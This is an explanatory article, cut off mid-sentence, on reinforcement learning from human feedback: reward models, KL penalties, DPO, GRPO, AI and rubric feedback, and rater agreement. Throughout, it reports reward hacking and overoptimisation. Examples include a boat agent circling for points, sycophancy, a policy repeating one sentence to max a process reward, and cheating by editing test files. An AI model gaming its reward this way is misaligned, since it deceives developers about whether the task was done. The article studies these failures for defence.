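# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: when optimising the reward helps and when it harms

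## How a language model is trained on human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine learning system on people's judgements of what it does. For language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the process has roughly three steps. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would choose, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Developers use RLHF when a good result is easy to recognise but hard to specify. For example, nobody knows how to write a program that checks whether a reply is helpful and tactful, but most people can read two replies and pick the better one.

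Training raises a score that is only a stand-in for what people want. Raising the score often improves the model, but it can also leave the model no better or make it worse.

### The procedure

A language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response, and it answers by drawing one response from that distribution. In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions. Here the language model is the policy, the prompt is the situation and the response is the action.

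After next-token training, a model can continue text plausibly but may not follow instructions. The standard procedure therefore begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good responses to sample prompts and developers train the model to imitate them. Developers usually keep a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model as the reference model, and measure how far later training moves the policy from it.

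Training a model to imitate human demonstrations has limits. Good demonstrations are expensive, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and qualities like tone or harmlessness rarely have one correct response to copy. Comparing responses is much easier than writing them, so the model produces two or more responses to the same prompt and human raters say which they prefer. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models. Asked who the South African president is, one model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the rater preferred that answer. The record of the comparison contains the prompt, the winner and the loser, but not the rater's reason, which may have been the correct name, the cautious advice or simply the fuller reply.

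Developers train a reward model on many such records. They normally take a language model and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, the score of a response to a prompt. During reinforcement learning, the policy answers new prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The usual algorithm has been proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much any one update can change the policy. No human takes part in this stage. Using a reward model therefore saves money, because people grade only a limited number of answers and the reward model grades the rest.

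### From comparisons to a score

Raters supply choices and training needs numbers. The bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give a 50% chance. A lead of 1 point gives about 73%, 2 points 88% and 3 points 95%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

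To fit the reward model, the training program uses the formula to compute the probability of each recorded choice from the model's current scores. It then adjusts the model to reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the response the rater chose scored 2 points higher than the other, the loss is 0.13. If it scored 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, so the largest adjustments come from confident mistakes.

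The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of the predicted preferences. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that such a shift also leaves the best policy unchanged. A score of 2 therefore means nothing on its own, and developers set the zero point by convention.

The formula also predicts that the chance of a wrong choice shrinks towards zero as the gap between two responses grows, but real raters sometimes misread or misclick even on easy pairs. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random.

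### What training maximises

One might expect the final step to maximise the average reward and nothing else. In practice developers subtract a penalty:

objective = average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference model. To compute it, one draws many responses from the policy, divides each response's probability under the policy by its probability under the reference model, and averages the natural logarithms of these ratios. The result, measured in nats, is zero when the two models are identical and would be 1 if the policy's responses were all about 2.7 times as likely as they had been under the reference model. The KL coefficient β sets how strongly training penalises this movement, so a smaller β amounts to optimising harder.

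Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gave two purposes for the penalty in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. It keeps the policy close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, and it discourages the policy from settling on a single way of answering. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) developed the second point in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the one response with the highest reward. This would happen even with a flawless reward, because nothing else in the objective favours variety in the model's responses (output diversity).

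With the penalty, the best policy has an exact form:

optimal probability = reference probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof of this known result, and the idea is easy to follow. Take logarithms of the formula and solve for the reward, then substitute that expression into the objective. The reference probabilities cancel, leaving

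objective = β × log Z − β × KL(policy ‖ optimal policy)

Training cannot change the first term. The second term measures how far the policy is from the optimal policy, and it is zero only when the two policies are the same.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. The table gives their probabilities under the reference model, their rewards, and the optimal probabilities for two values of β.

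| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

For β = 1, the three numerators are 0.5, 0.3 × 2.72 = 0.82 and 0.2 × 7.39 = 1.48. Dividing each by their sum, 2.79, gives the fourth column. The average reward rises from 0.70 under the reference model to 1.35, with a penalty of 0.32 nats. Giving C all the probability would earn the full reward of 2, but with a penalty of 1.61 nats the net value would be 0.39, which is worse than not training at all (0.70). At β = 0.25, the penalty for the same change from the reference model is a quarter as large, and the optimal model almost always answers C.

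Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior belief and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. This explains why β matters so much for rare responses. If the reference model makes a response a million times less likely than an ordinary one, the response needs a reward 13.8 points higher to become equally likely at β = 1, but only about 3.5 points higher at β = 0.25. Raters are also least likely to have seen rare responses, so a moderate scoring error on strange text can have a large effect when β is small, though little effect when β is large.

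The formula gives the policy that training aims for, but real training only approximates it. Z is a sum over every possible response, which is infeasible to compute, so PPO works from sampled responses.

### From backflips to InstructGPT

Before the method was applied to language, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used it on Atari games and simulated robots, asking people to compare video clips one to two seconds long. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, they taught a one-legged simulated robot to do repeated backflips, a behaviour for which it is unclear how to write a reward by hand. In a side experiment, they gathered all the comparisons at the start and never added more. An agent trained this way to play Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it repeated the same volley indefinitely.

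Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to summarising Reddit posts. Raters preferred summaries from their model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only with supervised learning, the figure was 43%.

Two years later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to general instructions with a model called InstructGPT. The team hired about 40 contractors and used some 13,000 prompts for the demonstrations, 33,000 for the comparisons and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning, which needed no human labels. Raters ranked between four and nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. They preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those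 of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Training on the demonstrations alone produced part of this gain, and reinforcement learning added more.

InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation, though the team greatly reduced this loss by mixing some of the original next-token training back in. The instructions to raters were also awkwardly mismatched. When labelling the reward model's training data, raters were told to put helpfulness to the user first, but in the final evaluations they were told to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which Ouyang and colleagues described as what they really cared about.

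### What developers have added since

Liu and colleagues describe the three-stage pipeline as still the standard starting point, and they also survey the methods developed around it. In many pipelines, another language model now makes some of the comparisons, often using a rubric, a written list of grading criteria. For mathematics and code, developers can replace the learned score with a verifier, a program such as a unit test or an answer checker that grades a response automatically. An RL environment consists of a training task, its tools and its grader. Some other methods act when the model answers a user instead of during training. Others skip the separate reward model, such as the direct preference optimisation of Rafailov and colleagues, which uses the optimum formula to train the policy directly from the comparisons.

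These sources of reward can go wrong in different ways, but none produces a score that fully matches what the designers want.

### The score and what it stands for

The proxy reward is the score that training maximises, whether it comes from a reward model, a verifier or a points counter. The true reward is what the designers want, and nobody measures it fully. In experiments, researchers replace it with a gold reward, which is a measure they trust more than the proxy, such as fresh judgements from human raters.

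A proxy reward can diverge widely from the true reward, as a boat-racing game shows. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described training an agent on the video game CoastRunners. They wanted it to finish the race and used the game's score as the reward, assuming that the score would reflect that goal. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets as they reappeared, so it never needed to finish. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20% higher than human players.

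DeepMind (2020) explained that the points were a shaping reward, an extra reward along the way that makes a task easier to learn, and that they had changed which behaviour was optimal. The optimiser was working correctly, so a better learning algorithm would have produced an agent that circled more effectively.

The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart: a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. A proxy may track the true reward well on the cases where people have compared the two, but optimisation moves the system towards other cases, especially those where the proxy overestimates the true reward. Stiennon and colleagues found a similar pattern with ROUGE, an automatic score that counts the words a summary shares with a reference text. ROUGE agreed with raters about 57% of the time on summaries from supervised models, but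 only about 50% of the time, the level of chance, on summaries from their feedback-trained models, even though they had not trained those models on ROUGE. When they optimised for ROUGE directly, quality peaked earlier and at a lower level than with the learned reward model.

Learned reward models have the same problem, but it appears later. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against one reward model with different values of β and had raters judge the summaries. Light optimisation improved them, but heavier optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the raters' preferences. Training past the point where a higher proxy reward stops raising the true reward is called overoptimisation.

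The three answers in the table can reproduce this pattern. Suppose the reward model is right about A and B but wrong about C, whose true reward is 0.3 instead of 2. The reference model's average true reward is then 0.36. At β = 1 it rises to 0.45, because the policy gives the worthless answer A less often. At β = 0.25 it drops to 0.32, below where training began. The average proxy reward rises from 0.70 for the reference model to 1.35 at β = 1 and 1.97 at β = 0.25, so a developer who watched only that number would see steady progress.

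Reward hacking, or gaming, means scoring highly through behaviour that the designers did not intend to reward. The boat's circling was reward hacking from the first lap, whatever happened in the rest of the training run. A chatbot is also reward hacking if it learns sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear instead of what is accurate, because raters liked agreeable answers. Reward hacking often occurs together with overoptimisation, but overoptimisation concerns the course of a training run and can happen without any identifiable trick, because many small scoring errors add up.

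A policy can also exploit a flaw in the reward and still get better overall. The reward models of Stiennon and colleagues gave higher scores to longer summaries, so the policies learned to write longer ones. Length explained about a third of the larger model's advantage over its supervised counterpart. After correcting for length, the team found that raters still preferred that model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

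Developers cannot tell whether training is helping just from a rising score or the discovery of a flaw. Much depends on the robustness of the reward, which is how well it still ranks responses correctly on the outputs that optimisation produces, rather than on those that raters saw. Reward diversity, the use of several reward models, criteria or groups of raters whose errors differ, may catch mistakes that a single score would miss. Developers can also always choose a larger β or stop sooner, though this gives up some of the possible gain.

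## Choosing where the reward comes from

Developers can take their training signal from people's comparisons, another model's judgements, a program that checks answers, or a mixture of these. Choosing an algorithm to update the policy using that signal is a separate decision. The two are easily confused because some algorithms became popular alongside one kind of signal. Direct preference optimisation began with human comparisons and group relative policy optimisation with mathematics problems, but both algorithms work with either.

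### Training directly on comparisons

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) keeps the human comparisons and drops the separate reward model. It starts from the formula for the optimal policy, solved for the reward:

reward = β × log(optimal probability / reference probability) + β × log Z

Nobody can compute Z in practice, but it is the same for every response to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so the last term cancels. Rafailov and colleagues therefore put the remaining term into the Bradley–Terry formula and fitted the policy to the comparisons exactly as one would fit a reward model. For a winning response W and a losing response L,

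loss = −log σ(β × log(π(W) / ref(W)) − β × log(π(L) / ref(L)))

Here π is the probability under the policy, ref is the probability under the reference model, and σ is the logistic function. The quantity β × log(π / ref) is the policy's implicit reward for a response. In the three-answer example from the previous section, the optimal policy at β = 1 raised the probability of answer C from 0.2 to 0.53 and cut that of answer A from 0.5 to 0.18. The implicit rewards are therefore 0.97 for C and −1.03 for A, which preserves the difference of 2 between their original rewards.

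When training starts, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every pair has a loss of log 2, or 0.69. Training lowers the loss by making W more likely relative to L. As with a reward model, the largest updates come from pairs in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

DPO takes little compute because it needs only one supervised training run on a fixed set of comparisons, with no separate reward model to train and no sampling from the policy during training. But the policy can still over-optimise, even without a separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two close relatives, with seven values of β,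 and asked GPT-4 how often the results beat human-written summaries. As the policy moved further from the reference model, the win rate rose and then fell. With a small β, the summaries were best after only a quarter of the data and got worse with further training. The largest models declined less than the smallest, and at the largest size there was almost no decline with IPO, a variant that aims for a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected summaries. Correcting for length did not eliminate over-optimisation.

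This happens because comparisons leave much of the policy undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the dataset contains two judgements, one for the first response over the second and one for the reverse. If the reference model gives those two responses equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the policy does the same. The policy could give each of them 50%, or it could give each 1% and put 98% on the third response, which no rater has seen. In ordinary RLHF, the policy would at some point produce the third response during training. The reward model would then score it (perhaps badly), and the KL penalty would reflect the shift away from the reference model. DPO's loss involves only the responses in the dataset. In a toy problem with a single recorded preference, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO and both relatives moved probability onto sequences outside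 the data while the two recorded sequences became less likely.

In their experiments with DPO, the training loss and the implicit reward's accuracy at sorting preference pairs gave almost no indication of how good the model's summaries were. A developer using DPO therefore cannot use the training curves to decide when to stop training, and has to evaluate the model's outputs.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can fail even with unlimited, consistent preferences. DPO's derivation assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over responses, but a real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so changing the probability of one response also changes others. The paper's example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with a single adjustable number θ that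 gives them weights of exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. At θ = 0 each response has a probability of one third and the average reward is 2. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first response and the third, the first usually wins, so training raises θ. Raising θ automatically lowers the probability of the second response, which has the highest reward. At θ = 0.5 the probabilities are 0.51, 0.19 and 0.31, and the average reward has dropped to 1.88.

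A one-parameter policy is far simpler than a language model, and the analysis strictly covers only small departures from the reference model. Still, it identifies something developers can check, namely which pairs they compare and how often. With an accurate reward model, two-stage RLHF would not lower the average reward in this setting. Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix, AuxDPO, which adds variables to the loss to give the fit more freedom, and they report better agreement with held-out human preferences.

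Much of DPO's practical weakness comes from stale data. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics. DPO on responses generated before training raised its accuracy on the Math500 test from 47.4% to 53.7%. DPO reached 58.9% when the current policy generated new responses after every 100 updates, and 58.7% when it did so after every update. Group relative policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning method, reached 58.1%. The standard errors are more than a point, so these last three results are indistinguishable. DPO's loss was therefore adequate once the responses were recent. But someone or something must judge the new responses, so a developer who trains this way still needs a reward source.

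### Letting a model do the judging

The judge of the new responses can be another language model, an arrangement called AI feedback.

The best-known version is constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. The constitution is a list of principles in plain language, for instance that a response should not help anyone commit a crime. In the first stage of training, the model answers a provocative prompt, criticises its answer against one principle and rewrites it, and developers fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model reads a prompt, two responses and a principle, and picks the response that fits the principle better. Developers train a reward model on these choices, as they would on human choices, and then run reinforcement learning as usual. Anthropic used the AI's comparisons for harmlessness and kept human comparisons for helpfulness.

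People still write the principles, but a few pages of text can replace many thousands of human labels. A developer who dislikes the result can edit a sentence and have the whole dataset relabelled, which takes only some computing. The principles are also public, unlike the habits of forty contractors. Human raters have biases too, which the next section covers.

The signal is useful only if the judge can recognise what the principle describes. Most current models can recognise an insult, but a model that does not know the safe dose of a drug will not notice a wrong one, however clearly the principle requires accuracy. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI feedback moves the gap between proxy and true reward to a new place. The reward now reflects one model's approximation of human values, including its blind spots and its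 preferences in language, and the policy can learn to exploit those preferences.

The choice of judge can make a large difference, as the Meta experiments show. Lanchantin and colleagues also trained models to follow everyday instructions and had two versions of GPT-4 grade the results. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, the older version gave their online DPO model a win rate of 83.1%, while the newer GPT-4o gave it 60.1%. The two judges broadly agreed on which training methods were better, but on a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, the older judge scored online DPO above group relative policy optimisation, 62.8 to 59.1, and GPT-4o scored it below, 50.4 to 54.3. The judges were used only for evaluation here, but if either had supplied the reward, the policy would have learned that judge's preferences.

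A sensible precaution is to have people label a sample of the same pairs and check where their labels differ from the judge's. High average agreement is not very reassuring if the disagreements all concern one kind of response, because the policy will learn to produce that kind.

### Checking answers with a program

For some tasks, a verifier can mark each answer 1 or 0, so nobody needs to judge quality. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). According to *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek introduced GRPO with its DeepSeekMath model to use fewer computing resources than PPO.

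PPO normally trains an additional network to predict how much reward the policy should expect, and then makes answers more likely if they beat the prediction. GRPO dispenses with that network. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each with the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If three of eight answers to a maths problem are correct, the mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) = 0.484. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 = +1.29, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 = −0.77. The eight advantages sum to zero. Training then raises the probability of every token in the correct answers and lowers that of every token in the wrong ones. It uses PPO's limit on the size of each update and usually a KL penalty.

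| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A single correct answer to a hard problem changes the model a lot, as does a single wrong answer to an easy one. Problems that the model always or never solves contribute nothing, which can waste a lot of computing. In one training run by Lanchantin and colleagues, roughly half the maths problems in each batch were lost because the sampled answers were all correct or all wrong. Training problems should therefore be ones the model solves only some of the time. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to problems where nearly all the answers are correct or nearly all are wrong. It triples the advantage of a single correct answer, from 0.875 to 2.65, but only doubles the advantage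 of each answer when three are correct. Lanchantin and colleagues left the division out.

The division can also limit the damage from a bad reward. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a terrible reward for models that answer questions about images. It gave 5 points for one exact sentence of refusal and took away 1 point for anything else. If three answers in a group of eight contain the sentence, GRPO assigns +1.29 to those three and −0.77 to the rest, because the division cancels the scale of the rewards. RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others and does not divide, would assign +4.29 and −2.57. A much larger model acting as evaluator classed 48–53% of the outputs as reward hacking with GRPO, against 67–68% with RLOO. GRPO slowed the damage but did not correct the reward, and a hacking rate of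 about half is still very bad.

Checking an answer with a verifier takes almost no compute, but it requires problems with trustworthy reference answers. Lanchantin and colleagues started from a public collection and removed problems that asked for proofs, which cannot be graded by matching a final answer. They also removed multiple-choice questions, because a model can pick an option without doing the reasoning, and synthetic problems, whose reference answers might be wrong. That left 261,440 problems. Their checker also had to treat 2/4, 0.5 and 1/2 as the same number. An overly strict checker would have penalised correct answers and taught the model to format numbers in a particular way.

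Within these limits the signal is about as robust as rewards get, because a model cannot make a wrong number pass by wording its answer cleverly. But the signal is narrow. As Wang and colleagues observe, a verifier that checks only the last line gives a careful derivation the same reward as a lucky guess with an invented justification. Software tests are easier to cheat, especially when the model can edit the test files. A later section covers such cases.

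### Scoring against a rubric

Many useful tasks have no single answer to match but do have identifiable requirements. Suppose a patient who takes a blood thinner asks whether ibuprofen is safe. A doctor could list what a good reply must contain and give each item a weight:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | 4 |
| Does not suggest stopping the blood thinner | 3 |
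| Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist | 2 |
| Uses plain language | 1 |

A grader model reads the reply and marks each criterion as met or not. A reply that omits only the advice to ask a professional scores 8 out of 10, or 0.8, and GRPO can use this number the same way it uses a verifier's 1 or 0. *Rubrics as Rewards*, a 2025 paper, applied this method to medicine and science with a separate rubric for each prompt. It also tried a looser version, where the grader reads all the criteria and gives one overall score. Some later methods revise the rubric during training.

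A rubric gives the grader much more specific instructions than constitutional AI does. With a general principle such as "be accurate", the judge has to work out what accuracy requires for this patient. A rubric lists those requirements, so a weaker grader can do a decent job. However, somebody has to write a list for each prompt. Developers often have a strong model draft the lists from expert answers, but then the drafts need checking too. Partial scores help in training because eight replies that would all fail a strict pass-or-fail test can still get different scores, which GRPO can learn from.

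Adding criteria does not necessarily make a rubric harder to game. Yao and colleagues built up the reward for their image models one element at a time and had the large evaluator model judge how much reward hacking resulted. When they rewarded only the form of the answer, which favoured refusing, 42.6% of the smallest model's outputs counted as hacking. Adding points for keywords from the reference answer brought this down to 25.5%. They then added points for mentioning evidence in the image and penalties for inventing it, but tested for both by looking for keywords, so the model could name objects without basing its answer on them. The figure went back up to 27.7%, and the rise was larger on ambiguous questions, from 30.6% to 36.7%.

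In a separate test on charts, Yao and colleagues replaced the keyword check with a model that judged whether the cited evidence was in the image, and hacking fell. This evidence is weaker because the same model served as both the training judge and the evaluator, so some of the improvement may reflect that model's biases. Even so, a criterion generally seems worth adding to a rubric only if the grader can check whether a reply meets it in substance.

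Larger policies did not make a bad reward safe. With the form-only reward, the share of hacking fell from 42.6% at 2 billion parameters to 18.3% at 32 billion, but the evaluator still judged 54.9% of the larger model's answers to be worse than before reinforcement learning. When the reward also included answer keywords, the evaluator judged 26.4% to be worse.

### Scoring each step of the reasoning

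A process reward model scores each step of a worked solution. In principle this fixes two drawbacks of the verifier, because it can penalise bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer and credit the good steps in a solution that ends in a mistake. GRPO can use these scores by giving each token the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps that follow it, as *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains. However, training a process reward model takes a lot of labour or compute, because individual steps must be labelled, either by people or by automated estimates of how often a partial solution leads to a correct answer.

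In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on only these scores. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME24), a hard competition for school students. They ran the experiment with two publicly available process reward models, and tracked both the process reward and the share of problems the policy solved throughout training.

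With the Skywork scorer, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. With the Qwen scorer, the reward reached a perfect 1.0 within 100 steps, while accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to reply to every problem with the same sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

The way step scores were turned into a single reward helps to explain the two failures. The Qwen scorer is designed to find the first mistake, so the team used the lowest step score as the reward for the whole solution. Each additional step could lower that reward, while a single harmless sentence with no mathematics contained no mistake to find. The Skywork scorer estimates the chance of eventual success, and the team used its score for the last step. Empty replies did not score well under this method, but elaborate text that resembled good reasoning did.

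To find out how much of the Skywork gain was style, the team had solutions to the 2025 examination reworded without changing the mathematics. The policy's average reward on these problems rose from 0.246 before training to 0.641 afterwards, and rewording lowered it to 0.472. Phrasing therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% remained after rewording, but it would be wrong to credit it to better reasoning, because the policy could solve so few of the training problems.

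Somewhat alarmingly, simpler tests would not have predicted this. When the team reworded ordinary solutions, both scorers' marks barely changed, which suggests that neither was sensitive to style. The team then searched for 100-token strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. These lifted the average from 0.24 to 0.95 on the smaller Skywork scorer, but the average fell on the Qwen scorer. Anyone choosing between the two on that evidence would have picked the Qwen scorer, which then failed faster and more completely in training. Deleting the question and leaving only the solution gave a better hint. This lowered the Qwen scorer's marks by only 0.07 points on average, so it was probably not checking whether the solution answered the question.

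The experiment was a hard test because the policy was small and the problems were far beyond it, so it rarely produced a correct solution that training could reinforce. A stronger policy on easier problems might do better with the same scorers. The team also did not combine process scores with a check of the final answer, which Tiwari and colleagues recommend. Such a check would have given the empty sentence no reward. Still, the experiment shows that a high process reward is not, by itself, evidence that a model has learned to reason.

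### Matching the reward to the task

Lanchantin and colleagues described DPO and GRPO in 2025 as the standard algorithms for this stage of training, and answer-matching as the standard set-up for mathematics. DeepSeek had used GRPO with rule-based checks to train R1, its reasoning model released in January 2025. By mid-2026, according to Yao and colleagues, more and more systems relied on automated rewards, including answer matchers, format checks and model judges. Developers can also combine reward sources. Lanchantin and colleagues trained a single model with a verifier for maths problems and a reward model for conversations, and on average it did better across both kinds of task than models trained on only one.

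The table gives a reasonable starting point for common kinds of task.

| Task | Reward source | When to trust it | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths with a definite answer, code with tests | Verifier, usually with GRPO | The references are correct, equivalent answers pass, and the model cannot alter the tests | Lucky guesses, invented reasoning, cheating on tests |
| Expert questions with several requirements, such as medical advice | Rubric scored by a model | The grader can judge each criterion by its meaning | Replies that mention the right things without substance |
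| Rules of conduct that people can state in words | AI feedback on written principles | The judge agrees with people on a varied sample | Needless refusals, pandering to the judge |
| Tone, helpfulness, creative writing | Human comparisons with a reward model | The comparisons cover the kind of response the policy now gives | Length, flattery, a uniform style |
| Modest improvements from an existing set of comparisons | DPO | Developers keep β fairly large and evaluate real outputs often | Probability moving to responses that nobody compared |
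| Long reasoning in which the steps matter | Process reward model together with a check of the result | Accuracy rises along with the process reward | Fluent nonsense, or replies that avoid the problem |

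## Collecting human preferences

Developers usually rely on human comparisons when no program can check an answer. Before a person picks the better reply, the developer chooses the person, the prompt, the replies to compare and the instructions, and all four choices affect the reward.

### Who rates, and what they see

Ouyang and colleagues chose the contractors for InstructGPT by testing how well applicants noticed harmful text and took account of different groups' preferences. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) points out that they also selected for agreement with OpenAI's own researchers. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out early versions of the model, with at most 200 from each customer. The contractors had not written these prompts, so they had to guess what the customer wanted. Over 96% of the data was in English.

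For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 people wrote their own prompts and rated the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Each rating links to a profile of the rater. Community Alignment, which Meta released in 2025, mixes the raters' own prompts with fixed ones that many people judge. The table compares both with HH-RLHF, Anthropic's older dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness.

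| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | 10 or more on 2,582 prompts |
| Raters' reasons | No | Per conversation | Per comparison, for 44% of them |

More raters do not help much if the replies are all alike. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between model-generated replies that the team had curated to reflect different values, such as religious tradition versus secular reasoning, and individual autonomy versus material security. In every country, choices varied widely on both dimensions. The team then gave the same prompts to 21 language models, whose English replies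 were nearly all secular and focused on autonomy. The models matched only 41% of the human preference scores.

Developers normally draw the candidate replies independently from one or more models. In 60–80% of cases, four replies drawn this way included no traditional reply, or none that stressed security. If a bereaved user would have liked a reply that drew on their faith, but no candidate did so, the rater cannot record that preference. Zhang and colleagues reduced the problem simply by asking one model to write four replies at once that represent diverse values. Traditional values then appeared in 60% of the sets instead of 15%. Models fine-tuned towards a particular value on the varied replies beat their originals about 70–90% of the time, while those fine-tuned on the ordinary replies did so hardly more often than chance. GPT-4o both labelled the training pairs and judged the results,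 so this experiment shows that models can learn the preference from the data, but not that people noticed the difference.

The instructions given to annotators also affect how often they agree. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for reward models that handle images, had three experts judge each reply. After the team told them to look for omissions as well as errors, and to concentrate on major ones, unanimous agreement about whether a reply was correct rose from 61% to 75%.

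### How often raters agree

In the InstructGPT project, two raters agreed on the better reply about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A separate group of raters who had not taken the screening test agreed 77% of the time, so screening was probably not the main reason for the agreement.

Newer figures are in the same range. *HREF* (2024), an evaluation of instruction following, found 67% agreement on average, ranging from 59.5% to 74.3% by type of task. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, reports 70% for helpfulness and 86% for harmlessness. In *TaP* (2025), which generates preference data automatically, human agreement was nearly 80%. The language models that labelled the same pairs agreed with one another over 90% of the time, though this may be because they have similar biases.

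When raters agree only 73% of the time, the disagreement could come from mistakes or from different preferences. If every pair has a better answer and each rater independently picks it 84% of the time, two raters agree 0.84² + 0.16² = 73% of the time. Two people picked at random also agree 73% of the time if neither answer is better but 84% of people prefer one and 16% prefer the other. Collecting more votes doesn't show which explanation is right. Stiennon and colleagues found that the majority choice of three raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single rater, but either explanation would produce an increase of roughly that size.

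Asking the same person twice helps to show how stable their preferences are. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of assistants that remember things about their users, had ten people repeat their judgements after three days. In 75 comparisons, they preferred the same reply only 68% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called a reply "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better", though the lower rate is hard to tell from chance in so small a sample. Some disagreement between people therefore comes from inconsistency within each person. Recording the strength of a preference helps developers find the judgements most likely to last, and the study used only the strong ones for its tests.

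### How a bias in the raters becomes a reward

Random mistakes mostly cancel out over many comparisons, but a shared bias does not. Suppose one reply agrees with a user's mistaken claim, another corrects it, and raters pick the agreeable one 55% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula turns this into a score gap of ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. By the formula for the optimal policy, if the reference model gives both replies the same probability, then

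policy's odds = raters' odds^(1/β)

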